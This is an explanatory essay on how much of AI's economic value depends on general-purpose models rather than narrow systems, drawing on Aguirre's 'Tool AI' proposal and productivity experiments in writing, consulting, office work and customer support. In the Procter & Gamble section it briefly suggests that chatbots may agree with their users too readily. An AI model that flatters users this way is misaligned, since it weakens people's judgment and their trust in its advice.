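# How much of AI's economic value depends on generality rather than narrow competence

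## What counts as general or narrow, and how the loss would be measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of work they can do. A chess program only plays chess, while a large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 can draft a letter, repair a computer program and explain a tax form without being built separately for each job. GPT-4 is a *general-purpose model*, meaning that its developers trained it on broad data and it can do many unrelated tasks on request. The most capable general-purpose models at any given date are called *frontier models*. A *narrow system* can do, or is allowed to do, only one task or one small family of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment written for governments, makes nearly the same distinction.

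Some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI want the law to favour narrow AI. The strictest version would be a *narrow-systems regime*, which permits only AI systems whose range of operation is specified and limited. Under such a regime, society would lose whatever economic value comes from generality. Those who favour limits tend to expect this loss to be small. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave a much-quoted version of this view. He wrote in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2025) that if humanity holds back from the most powerful AI, "we may lose surprisingly little".

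### What Aguirre claims

Aguirre reads the letters of AGI (usually "artificial general intelligence") as autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is independence of action, and it is high when a system can carry out long tasks in the real world without much human oversight. Generality is breadth of scope, including tasks the system wasn't trained for. Intelligence is competence, which he counts as strong when it matches human experts on whatever the system does best. He classes a self-driving car as autonomous but not general, AlphaFold (Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins) as intelligent but not general, and GPT-4 as general but falling short on the other two. He sees the acute danger in systems that are strong in all three, and he wants governments to stop them.

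He calls everything else "Tool AI", which includes narrow systems, general "oracles" that answer questions without acting, and general systems at human rather than superhuman level. Advanced coding assistants are one of his examples. His proposed cap on training computation, 10^27 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), was more than any company had used when the essay appeared in March 2025. A Tool AI world could therefore keep nearly every chatbot available then, subject to the safety checks he asks for.

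So Aguirre uses the famous phrase to answer a question about containing a runaway to superintelligence, not to make a claim about narrow systems, though in the heading above it he promises almost everything humanity wants without AGI. His evidence also mixes general and narrow systems. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks that language models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of growth even if nobody trained a bigger one. That is an argument for stopping at a certain size of general model. Aguirre also points to systems for speech, images and scientific prediction, which are narrow, superhuman at their tasks and often need little computation to train (AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of what GPT-4 did). These examples are relevant to a narrow-systems regime, but he cautions that driving, though nominally a narrow task, takes extensive knowledge of the world to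 do reliably enough.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) go further than Aguirre. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that an intelligence need not be general to be extremely useful. They cite humans, who are useful even though they specialize in the tasks that mattered to their evolution. They also argue that a system that spends finite energy on a finite set of tasks should beat one that spreads the same energy over an infinite set. That seems right for infinite sets, but chatbots cover only roughly what people write about, and those subjects have a good deal in common. Also, the goal they propose in place of AGI is a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important, which no regulator would call narrow.

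*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) makes an argument closer to the economics. It argues that most applications need only enough generality for the task, so one should choose the model with the highest ratio of performance in its domain to energy use plus weighted cost. A small specialist does well on this measure. But the numerator counts only performance inside the domain, which sets the value of the model's other abilities to zero when their value is the question in dispute.

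### Three ways to be narrow

A system is narrow *by training* if its developers trained it on one domain and it can do nothing else. Examples include AlphaFold, chess programs and weather models. A narrow system can still be large. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the European Union's AI Act, give a rough test for a general-purpose model: it was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained with ten times that much computation only to transcribe speech passes this test, but the guidelines do not count it as general-purpose if transcription is all it does competently. The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. For the same reason, it is hard to make a language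 model that is truly narrow by training, and even one trained only on insurance contracts has learned to read and write.

Developers can also start from a general *base model* and make it narrow *by adaptation*. They fine-tune it, i.e. train it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. The usual reason is a shortage of data. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, explained this with sonnets in a reply to Eevee's *Does generality pay?* (2020), a forum post about GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year. With a trillion Shakespearean sonnets to learn from, the best way to build a sonnet writer would probably be to train it on sonnets alone. Shakespeare left rather fewer, so it works better to train on English at large and fine-tune on Shakespeare afterwards. The finished product may do only one thing, but it has a general model for a parent. (The term *domain-specific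 model* covers models of either origin, as long as the training or further training was for one field, such as finance or medicine.)

Finally, a system can be narrow *by confinement*, meaning that the underlying model stays fully general but the company deploying it restricts it to one job. An airline's chat assistant, for example, might run on a frontier model with instructions and filters that keep it to bookings and baggage. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) argues that this makes commercial sense because narrowing a general model is fairly easy, while broadening a specialist usually means rebuilding it from something more general. A few firms therefore carry the capital cost of general models, and many others build single-domain products on top of them.

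Lawmakers could classify the airline assistant as either general or narrow. EU law distinguishes a model from the system built around it. Under Recital 100 of the AI Act, a system that contains a general-purpose model counts as general-purpose if the system itself can serve a variety of purposes, which the airline assistant arguably cannot. Aguirre, however, would shield narrow AI from the strictest liability only if it has a fixed and limited range of tasks that it is "specifically designed and trained for", which seems to exclude a general model that has been restricted to a few tasks. He values narrow AI for safety because its range of operation is as predictable as that of ordinary software, and a filter around a general model gives weaker assurance of that.

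Adapted models raise a different problem because they have to be made from a base model. When Aguirre counts the computation behind a fine-tuned model, he includes the base model's. For a distilled model (a small one trained on a larger one's outputs), he includes the larger model's too. A ban on training general models would thus cut off the supply of adapted ones, except those made from existing base models. A milder law might let laboratories train general models as raw material but release only the fine-tuned specialists. But somebody would have to pay for a base model without being able to sell the model itself, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

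| Kind of narrow system | Example | Law bans training general models | Law allows them only as raw material for specialists | Law allows them inside single-job products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By training | AlphaFold | survives | survives | survives |
| By adaptation | sonnet writer | no new base models | survives | survives |
| By confinement | airline assistant | no new models to confine | lost | survives |

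### From a productivity gain to a share lost

The value of generality is what a general system delivers minus what the *best narrow substitute* would have delivered, meaning the most useful narrow system that could do the job if general-purpose models were not allowed. Suppose a general assistant saves an office worker ten hours a month on translating letters. If the firm would otherwise buy a translation program that saves nine hours, generality is worth one hour a month. Experiments on AI assistants seldom measure what the substitute would deliver. They typically compare people who have the assistant with people who have no AI, so the measured gain in this case would be the full ten hours.

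*ForgeSystem* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to make software to order, applies the same logic to specialised tools. It counts a tool's benefit only over whatever would otherwise have served the need, and requires that benefit to exceed the tool's full cost, including testing, human input and maintenance. The cost condition matters a great deal for a narrow-systems regime, because a substitute that engineers could build may still not be worth building. Translation has millions of users, but perhaps a dozen people want to turn a choir's handwritten seating plan into a spreadsheet. Nobody will make a product for them, so they will go back to doing it by hand. Cheaper AI might lower the cost of such made-to-order tools, and *ForgeSystem* includes estimates of how the price of a given level of performance has fallen from one model to the next. But those are general-purpose models, which the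 regime would forbid.

The quantity to estimate is the *share forfeited*, the part of the gains from AI that would disappear if every use had to fall back on its best narrow substitute:

share forfeited = 1 − Σ w(i) · r(i)

The sum runs over all uses of AI. For each use i, w(i) is its share of the total gains (so the w's add up to 1), and r(i) is the fraction of the gain from that use that its best narrow substitute keeps.

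Suppose a toy economy has two uses for AI. Customer support brings in 40% of the gains (w = 0.4), and a narrow system keeps 90% of them (r = 0.9). Writing brings in the other 60% (w = 0.6), but its narrow substitute keeps only 30% (r = 0.3). The regime keeps 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54, or 54% of the gains, and forfeits 46%. Writing accounts for 42 of those 46 percentage points, and even a fairly large error in the estimate for support would change the total only slightly.

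The value of r also depends on which narrow systems the law allows. If it allows confinement, a frontier model locked to editing text becomes a legal substitute for the general writing assistant. If r for writing then rises to, say, 0.9, the share forfeited falls from 46% to 10%, even though the technology and what people want from it haven't changed.

Eevee proposed a similar comparison in 2020 to test whether GPT-3 showed that generality is economically worthwhile. It would compare the total cost of producing the best specialised language systems with the cost of producing GPT-3. If GPT-3 cost less at equal competence, the market would favour generality. Eevee also noted that GPT-3 takes instructions in plain language and can attempt tasks for which no specialised system exists. But a cost comparison shows only which approach is cheaper, while the share of AI's value that would be lost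 without generality depends on how large the general system's advantage is in each use.

The formula treats uses as independent, but Garfinkel pointed out in the same discussion that separate systems take effort to coordinate, and that people who can't predict which tasks will come up have a reason to prefer one system that handles most of them. Neither problem belongs to any single use, so the sum will tend to understate the loss. It also leaves out delay. Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI, and calls this a real cost. The formula could also overstate the loss, because r measured on today's narrow tools is probably too low. Companies barred from general models would put their money and talent into narrow ones, though nobody knows how far that would raise r.

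The percentage lost also depends on the denominator. Suppose the general assistants in the toy economy produce 100 units of value, of which the regime forfeits 46, and narrow systems already in use produce another 300, which the regime leaves alone. The loss is then 46% of the gains from general assistants and 11.5% of the value of all AI. Aguirre remarks that people use far more of the older, narrow AI than they think, in speech recognition, image processing and the ranking of newsfeeds. Someone who expects most of AI's benefits to survive may well have the larger total in mind. The smaller total is more informative for judging what generality is worth, because the larger one includes systems that nobody proposes to ban and so can make almost any loss look minor.

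The total becomes very uncertain if it includes future gains. The forecasts in AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) have AI adding between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to annual growth over a decade. Losing 46% of that would be hard to detect in the statistics at the low end, but would remove almost 14 points of growth a year at the high end. No single share fits the whole range, though, because the highest forecasts presumably involve AI that does much of the economy's work unsupervised, which makes autonomy matter as well as generality. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a growth model from the research organisation RAND, compares assistive tools with autonomous agents. It therefore estimates the loss from doing without autonomy, not generality, since an assistive tool can be as general as GPT-4.

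## Writing and consulting with off-the-shelf chatbots

The best-known experiments on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or computer code) gave people a general chatbot that nobody had adapted to their jobs. They didn't also test a narrower product, but some of their side results help to estimate what one would have achieved. Two of the experiments, from 2023, used GPT-3.5 and an early GPT-4. Later models have since surpassed both, so the exact size of the gains is now mostly of historical interest, but where they came from is still informative.

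### Short writing tasks

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), recruited 453 college-educated professionals through an online survey platform. The participants were marketers, grant writers, business consultants, data analysts, human-resources staff and managers. Each did two 20- to 30-minute writing tasks that resembled work in their occupation, such as a press release, a short report, an analysis plan or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it on the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the same extra step. Experienced professionals in the same occupations graded the work on a seven-point scale without knowing who had used ChatGPT. Participants could more than double their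 $10 fee by writing well.

On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average. The group with access to ChatGPT took about 11 minutes (40%) less, and its grades were 18% higher. The effect of using ChatGPT was probably larger, because a fifth of the treatment group chose not to use it and about 10% to 20% of the control group used it anyway.

The gap between strong and weak writers also shrank. In the control group, people who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second (a correlation of 0.41), but with ChatGPT the correlation was only 0.14. Participants with low first grades gained one to two points and saved time, while those with high grades only saved time. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) found a similar narrowing between people with more and less education in a later randomised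 experiment. The difference in underlying skill remained and showed up again in a follow-up exercise without AI.

The levelling occurred because most people handed in what ChatGPT had written. A third of the treatment group reported no editing. Those who did edit were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text, and longer editing didn't bring better grades. Noy and Zhang also had evaluators grade raw ChatGPT output, and the participants' versions scored no higher.

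So nearly all of the gain came from one function, turning a short description into a finished draft. A grammar checker works on text that somebody has already written, so it could have saved only a little of the 11 minutes. It also couldn't have done much for content and originality, where the graders' marks rose about as much as they did for writing quality. A library of templates would have done better on press releases and routine emails, but the user still has to fill in the template.

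A program that only turns a few facts into a press release might well have matched ChatGPT on press releases. Such products suited the tasks in this experiment because a short prompt could describe each task completely and fairly generic prose was good enough. But the participants would have needed several products, including one for analysis plans and another for delicate emails. The developers would probably have had to build each one on a general language model, because examples of a single kind of document would be too little to learn from, just as Shakespeare's sonnets alone would be too little for a program that writes sonnets. The narrow substitutes for these tasks could keep nearly all of the gain if the law allows a general model inside a single-job product. Otherwise, only grammar checkers and templates remain, and they keep rather little of it.

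Participants' behaviour after the experiment suggests that they wanted ChatGPT for more than the assigned tasks. Two weeks later, 34% of the former treatment group had used it at work in the past week, against 18% of the control group. After two months the figures were 42% and 27%. They used it for recommendation letters, replies to customers, brainstorming, rough drafts of emails and editing. Users rated its usefulness at 3.7 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 during the experiment. Of those who weren't using it, about a third said that it was no use in their job, mostly because it had no information about their customers or products. A general assistant with access to the firm's documents could meet that complaint, so the tool needn't be narrow.

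### One project, eighteen tasks

A consultant's work is more varied. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants who do not manage others. The figures below come from the 2026 journal version unless marked otherwise. Every consultant first did a practice task without AI and was then randomly assigned to do the main work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts. GPT-4 ran with its default settings on a platform that worked much like ChatGPT.

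About half of the consultants (385) had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan everything from the first idea to the launch, through 18 tasks covering creativity, analysis, writing and persuasion. An executive at a large footwear company confirmed that the tasks covered the company's usual process. Compared with consultants without GPT-4, those with it completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Human graders scored their answers about 32% higher, though the 2023 working paper put the gain in quality at more than 40%. Quality rose substantially on all four types of task, and design students with footwear experience who regraded the answers found an even larger improvement.

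The weaker consultants again seemed to gain the most. In the 2023 version, those who had done badly on the practice task improved on their own scores by 43%, and the others by 17%. Part of that difference is probably regression to the mean, since people who happen to do badly once tend to do better the next time. Noy and Zhang avoided this problem by checking the pattern against a control group.

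Dell'Acqua and colleagues also checked whether fewer spelling and grammar errors could explain the gain in quality. The results hardly changed when they adjusted for the number and rate of these errors, so a grammar checker would have produced almost none of the gain.

It is easy to think of narrow products that would do a single task better than a chatbot. The table gives one example for each type of task, along with the information the product would need from the rest of the project.

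| Type of task | Example from the shoe project | Possible narrow product | What it would need from other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creativity | propose ten shoes for a neglected market or sport | idea generator | little |
| Analysis | divide the footwear market by type of user | market-research program | perhaps the chosen sport |
| Writing | draft a press release | press-release writer | the shoe and its intended buyers |
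| Persuasion | tell employees why the shoe will beat its rivals | memo template | the shoe, its buyers and its rivals |

For the last of the 18 tasks, consultants had to outline a 2,500-word article that drew on all their earlier answers. A single-purpose product could write this outline only if the consultant gave it the whole project.

Passing information between products takes time, and GPT-4 saved consultants little time on each task. The control group took 5,023 seconds (about 84 minutes) to complete the first 17 tasks. Consultants with GPT-4 alone were 1,388 seconds faster, or about 82 seconds per task, and those who also received training were 1,129 seconds faster, or about 66 seconds per task. A consultant who had to open a different program for each task and explain the shoe again could easily lose those savings, although some of the improvement in quality might remain. Participants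 in the writing experiment saved 11 minutes on a single document, so a minute spent setting up a specialised tool would hardly have mattered to them.

Narrow products could perhaps do every part of a mixed job, but the parts are small and depend on one another, so moving between products uses up much of the gain. This seems to be the best argument that mixed jobs need one broad tool. A company that launches a shoe every month could avoid the switching by linking its narrow products so that each one automatically receives the results of the last. Linking them would be less worthwhile for a consultant who will be working for a bank next month.

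A later experiment suggests another disadvantage of splitting up a job. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in *Organization Science* in 2026, studied 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, who spent a day in the summer of 2024 on real product problems from their own business units. Some worked alone and others in pairs of one research specialist and one commercial specialist. A random half of each group had a tool based on GPT-4. Pairs without AI produced proposals 0.24 standard deviations better than those of people working alone without it. Individuals with AI did at least as well as those pairs (0.37 standard deviations above the same baseline), and pairs with AI did hardly better (0.39).

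Among people working alone without AI, the research specialists tended to propose technical solutions and the commercial specialists commercial ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. The chatbot seems to have given people some of what they would otherwise get from a colleague in another department. A researcher could not have learned much about what shoppers want from a tool limited to chemistry. The company could also supply a marketing tool, but the researcher would then have to know when to consult it and what to ask.

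A regulator might still permit a "product development assistant", built on a general model and limited to launching consumer goods. The assistant would probably keep most of the gains in both experiments. But it would have to generate ideas, analyse markets and write persuasively about anything from shoes to nappies, so it would need most of the general chatbot's abilities even though it is narrow in serving only one occupation.

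### The business case that GPT-4 got wrong

The other 373 consultants instead had to advise the chief executive of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed the case so that GPT-4 would give the wrong answer to anyone who simply pasted in the materials, and they tested it several times beforehand.

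Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who used GPT-4 without the training and 60% of those who used it with the training. Across both AI groups, consultants were about 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They also finished 18% sooner without the training and 30% sooner with it. Graders who didn't know the correct answer found the AI users' recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong.

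A narrow product would have been better than the general one for this task. A tool that only writes press releases can't recommend a brand, so the consultants would have done the analysis themselves, and most would have got it right. A fair estimate of what generality is worth has to count the harm general tools do in cases like this against the gains.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues blame over-reliance, and suggest that the danger is greater when a system does very well on neighbouring tasks. If so, GPT-4's breadth led the consultants to trust it where it was weak. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't quite prove it. The consultants who did the business case had not worked on the shoe project and had done their practice task without AI, so they had not just seen GPT-4 succeed at something similar. Their trust may have come from earlier use of ChatGPT. People also over-trust narrow systems,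 and research on "automation bias" (accepting a machine's advice too readily) is much older than chatbots. Still, a general chatbot makes the mistake easier because it will answer almost any question fluently, including those it handles badly.

The 19-point figure doesn't show how often this happens at work. It comes from a single task, chosen because the model failed at it, and from the GPT-4 of spring 2023. A newer model might well solve the case. Users would then presumably give it harder problems, so the risk may remain, but this experiment can't show how large it is now.

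The Procter & Gamble study found a milder weakness in judgment. Each participant or pair came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37% for pairs with AI. *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that chatbots may agree with their users too readily, or that people may understand ideas less well when AI helped produce them. Still, the AI users' ideas were so much better on average that the ones they chose were better too.

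### Assistants in ordinary offices

People in the writing and consulting experiments did set tasks in a limited time, whereas office workers have to discover for themselves when an assistant is useful. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a six-month trial with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, run between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half of the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document programs. Microsoft recruited the firms and employed three of the four authors, though the authors had full discretion over the results. The data came from activity logs, which record how long people spent on different activities but not what they wrote.

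*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report, describes Copilot as a general-purpose tool that can summarise emails, meetings and documents; draft emails, documents and slides; and find information on the web or in company files.

The clearest effect was on email. Workers spent 11.7 hours a week on it before the trial. Access to Copilot reduced this by 1.3 hours on average, and using it in more than half of the weeks reduced it by 3.6 hours, or 31%. The saving appeared in the first month and lasted throughout the trial. Workers replied to about as many emails as before, so they seem to have done the same work in less time. Their time in meetings did not change, although that was where they used Copilot most. They did not complete more documents, but each took somewhat less time. This improvement was far smaller than Noy and Zhang had found, and it was statistically clear only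 for documents that several people worked on.

The gains therefore persisted outside the laboratory, but they were modest relative to the whole working week. In a 40-hour week, 1.3 hours is about 3% and 3.6 hours is 9%. One reason is that people spend little time on the kind of task the writing experiment tested. Even regular users of Microsoft Word spent only 1.6 hours a week in it, so cutting that time by 40% would have saved them less than 40 minutes. The trial may also have understated what assistants can do. Workers in the control group were free to use ChatGPT, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot, which made it hard for teams to change how they worked together. Dillon and colleagues expected larger changes once whole organisations adapted.

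These results are surprisingly favourable to narrow products. Most of the measured saving was in email, so a program that only summarised, sorted and drafted emails might have saved nearly as much time. Another program could have summarised meetings. Most people would call both programs narrow because each would have a single function. But employees write emails about everything that happens in a firm, so the email program would have to handle contracts, complaints and holiday plans. In practice it would almost certainly be a general language model restricted to email. A law that permitted only systems trained for one domain would leave offices with tools such as spam filters and keyword search. An email program would also miss benefits that the logs couldn't measure, such as a better presentation or a company file that somebody would otherwise not have found.

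Other studies suggest that people find general assistants useful for only part of what they can do. Copilot users surveyed in *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) rated it helpful for analysis, writing and finding information, but much less so for learning and networking. Administrative employees found it more useful than scientific staff did. Narrow tools are also still in use. One of the ten Copilot users interviewed for *Beyond Training* (2025) ran a technical-writing firm that also used Quillbot, a tool for rewording text.

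A mixed job also does not guarantee that an AI assistant will help. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a randomised experiment in Kenya that gave small business owners an AI assistant through WhatsApp. Few jobs are more mixed than theirs, but Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that the experiment found no overall effect. Stronger entrepreneurs benefited from the advice, while weaker ones tended to do worse when they followed it. This is the reverse of the levelling in the writing experiment, perhaps because business owners have to judge which advice to take, while the writers could hand in the draft.

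There is less evidence on whole companies. A survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, reported by AI News (2026), found only modest effects on productivity over the previous three years. Most experiments are too short to settle the question. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that such productivity studies last from a single session to some months, and mostly measure output while people still have the tool.

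Small gains in the field don't by themselves show that generality matters less, because workers may neglect narrow products as they do general ones. In the Copilot trial, the typical worker with access used the assistant in only 39% of weeks, and average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. People who used one assistant so irregularly probably would not have learned to use half a dozen separate products, even if each had been as good at its own task.

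## Customer support with a general model tuned to one job

In the office trial, employees had to work out for themselves what a general assistant was good for, and it saved them about 3% of the working week. A software company that gave its customer-support staff an assistant for one specific job got much more out of it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 people who answer technical questions by chat for a Fortune 500 firm that sells business software. The customers are small American businesses, and most of the support workers are in the Philippines. A chat lasts about 40 minutes on average, most of it spent finding out what is wrong. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. (The 2023 draft gave 14%.)

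### What the assistant did

An outside AI company built the assistant by fine-tuning GPT-3 on a large set of support conversations labelled with their outcomes, such as whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took. The company gave more weight to conversations by the best workers. A further round of training favoured replies that showed empathy or pointed to the right technical documents, and discouraged unprofessional language.

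The finished program followed each chat and suggested replies, such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", and links to the firm's internal documentation. Only the worker could see the suggestions, and they could send a suggested reply, rewrite it or ignore it. On average, workers followed 38% of the suggestions. When the training data had too little on a topic, the program suggested nothing.

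### How a staggered introduction identifies the effect

The firm couldn't give everyone the assistant at once. Each worker first needed a three-hour training session, only two people ran the sessions, and the budget capped the number of users. The average share of each team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% by January 2021. In the months between, people on the same team did the same job, some with the assistant and some without.

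Workers with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour and those who never received it resolved 1.7, but comparing these figures would exaggerate the benefit because the first group already resolved 2.0 before getting it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in each worker's output after gaining access and subtracts the change over the same months among workers without access. Measuring changes within each worker removes lasting differences in ability, and subtracting the other group's change removes anything that affects everybody, such as the tax season. They also adjusted for workers improving with time in the job. This left a gain of 0.30 problems an hour on a base of 1.97, or 15%. Without the adjustments for individual ability and experience, the estimate would have been 24%.

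The method assumes that output would have followed the same trend in both groups if nobody had received the assistant. Managers chose who went first, so they might have picked people who were about to improve anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis using the date when a worker's team first got access, which depends less on a manager's opinion of that worker. The estimated gain was larger, at 0.55 problems an hour. An early pilot with about 50 workers, half of them chosen at random, gave similar results, although data on its control group were missing, so the comparison used all other workers without access. Output also rose in the first month of use and stayed up, which would be unlikely if the assistant had simply gone to people who were gradually improving.

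The gain was in speed. The average chat became 3.7 minutes (8.5%) shorter, and workers also handled more chats at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved hardly changed on average.

### Whose habits it spread

With the assistant, the fifth of workers who had performed worst beforehand resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the top fifth showed no significant change. Workers in their first month resolved 0.7 more problems per hour, and those with more than a year in the job showed no gain. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as workers without it who had been there for more than six months.

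The best workers began solving a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers became a little less satisfied. Perhaps these workers accepted adequate suggestions from the assistant when they could have written something better. This could become a larger problem over time, because later versions of the assistant learn from the best workers' chats.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passed on the best workers' habits to the others. It was designed to do so, and the workers' messages provide some evidence that it did. On a scale of textual similarity from 0 to 1, the messages of strong and weak workers scored 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it. That is a fair amount of convergence, since messages the same worker wrote in different months scored only 0.67. The weaker workers' writing also changed more than the stronger workers' did.

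Software failures provided another test. When the assistant crashed, workers who had been using it still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, and the effect was larger for those who had used it longer. The effect appeared among workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. The workers who followed the suggestions seem to have learned something they could use on their own. Crashes were rare, so these estimates are noisy. A change in what customers asked about could also have affected the similarity scores.

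Some of the benefit may have come from GPT-3's general training rather than from colleagues' support chats. Workers' English became clearer and more idiomatic, especially in the Philippines, and they could have learned that from a model trained only on ordinary English text. The study can't separate the two sources.

### Which rules would have kept the gain

The assistant handled a narrow range of subjects. Two subjects (payroll and taxes, and access to accounts) made up half of all chats, and 16 subjects covered more than 90%. The workers didn't need a system that could also do unrelated jobs. A law that allowed general models only inside single-job products would therefore have kept nearly all of the 15% gain, as would a law that allowed them only as a base for building specialized models.

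A ban on training general models, by contrast, would have ruled out GPT-3. The firm could have tried to train a model on its own conversations, but the study's dataset contains only 3 million chats. Even at a thousand words each, that would be 3 billion words, while GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A model trained on a hundredth as much text could probably learn to recognise common problems and choose a stock reply, but it would be much worse at writing a new one. The loss under such a ban therefore depends on how useful software can be if it only sorts problems and retrieves answers.

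### What older support software achieved

*COTA* (Molino, Zheng and Wang, 2018) describes a system of this kind at Uber, trained on 2.8 million of the company's support tickets. It suggested the three most likely types of problem and the three most suitable reply templates, but could not write replies itself. In tests on past tickets, the better of two versions had the right template among its three suggestions 75% of the time. Uber then randomly assigned thousands of support workers to work with or without the suggestions. The system reduced the time spent on each ticket by about 10%, and customers were at least as satisfied as before.

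That is slightly more than the 8.5% cut in chat time from the GPT-3 assistant. But Uber's tickets were much easier, typically around 250 characters about a lost item or a wrong fare, and a standard reply was often enough. Standard replies would presumably have helped less in a 40-minute conversation about payroll software. For simple requests, a narrowly trained system can evidently save a good deal of time.

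An experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba comes closer to a direct comparison. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 recently hired support workers, all of whom could search a library of stock replies by keyword. For four weeks in early 2024, a randomly chosen half also had an assistant built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of general language models, and tuned for customer support. At the start of each chat, it suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

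The assistant provided little benefit beyond the library. Workers identified the problem about three seconds (8.2%) faster, and the whole chat, which lasted nearly eight minutes, was about six seconds (1.1%) shorter. Ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Customers were just as likely to return with the same problem.

One reason is that workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using them every time would have shortened chats by 4.2%. Workers also had to wait for sellers or other departments to approve a solution, and company rules limited which solutions they could offer, which limited how much better writing could help. As in the American firm, the weakest workers benefited most. The best fifth did worse, and their ratings fell by 0.28 points, apparently because they switched between chats more often and kept customers waiting.

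The experiment didn't compare the library with having no software, so it can't show what fraction of the total gain the older tool provided. It does suggest that a language model adds little value when requests are standard and workers already have good templates.

### Automated support since 2025

More recent systems answer customers themselves instead of only advising staff, and trials of them allow a cleaner comparison between kinds of narrow system. The best comparison comes from the technology company T-Tech. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) tested systems that answer T-Tech customers' questions about rewards for inviting friends. For nine days they randomly assigned about 19,000 customers to the company's existing bot, which follows a fixed procedure, or to one of several newer systems, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a smaller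 model that T-Tech had tuned for the job.

| System | How it is narrow | Conversations closed without a human | Compared with GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing bot | fixed procedure | 63.3% | 74% |
| T-Tech's tuned model | by adaptation | 84.4% | 99% |
| GPT-5.5 limited to this job | by confinement | 85.2% | 100% |

Compared with having people handle every conversation, the old bot automated about three quarters as much work as GPT-5.5, and the tuned model automated almost as much as GPT-5.5.

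The figure for the old bot overstates its performance, because customers sometimes give up without an answer. In a second trial, reviewers found at least one error in 25.9% of the old bot's conversations and 9.3% of the tuned model's. The old bot's customers were also more likely to contact support again within 48 hours (34.1% against 28.9%). A crude correction is to apply these error rates to the conversations each system closed in that trial and count only those without an error. The old bot then closes about 47% of conversations correctly and the tuned model 73%, so the old bot provides 64% of the tuned model's benefit. These results cover one simple subject at one company, whose own engineers ran the trial. A fixed procedure would probably do worse on harder questions.

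The tuned model still depended on general models. T-Tech started from Qwen3.6-27B, an open general model, and used GPT-5.2 to check which claims in past staff replies had evidence behind them, so that training would reward only those claims. On a set of difficult past requests, an automated judge found unsupported claims or broken rules in 69% of the original Qwen model's written answers, 17.5% of GPT-5.5's, and 9% of the tuned model's.

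*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from universities, reports much weaker results from an earlier experiment at Alibaba. In August 2024 the company let an AI agent handle standard requests under human supervision. Fewer than 10% of chats qualified, and the agent completed only 35% of the chats it handled without a person taking over. Qualifying chats became 16.8% shorter and customers didn't return more often, but ratings fell by 0.41 points. Ratings were lower even when the agent finished the job alone, so customers may have disliked its manner. The technology has improved a great deal since then, and the experiment compared AI with people, not a general system with a narrow one.

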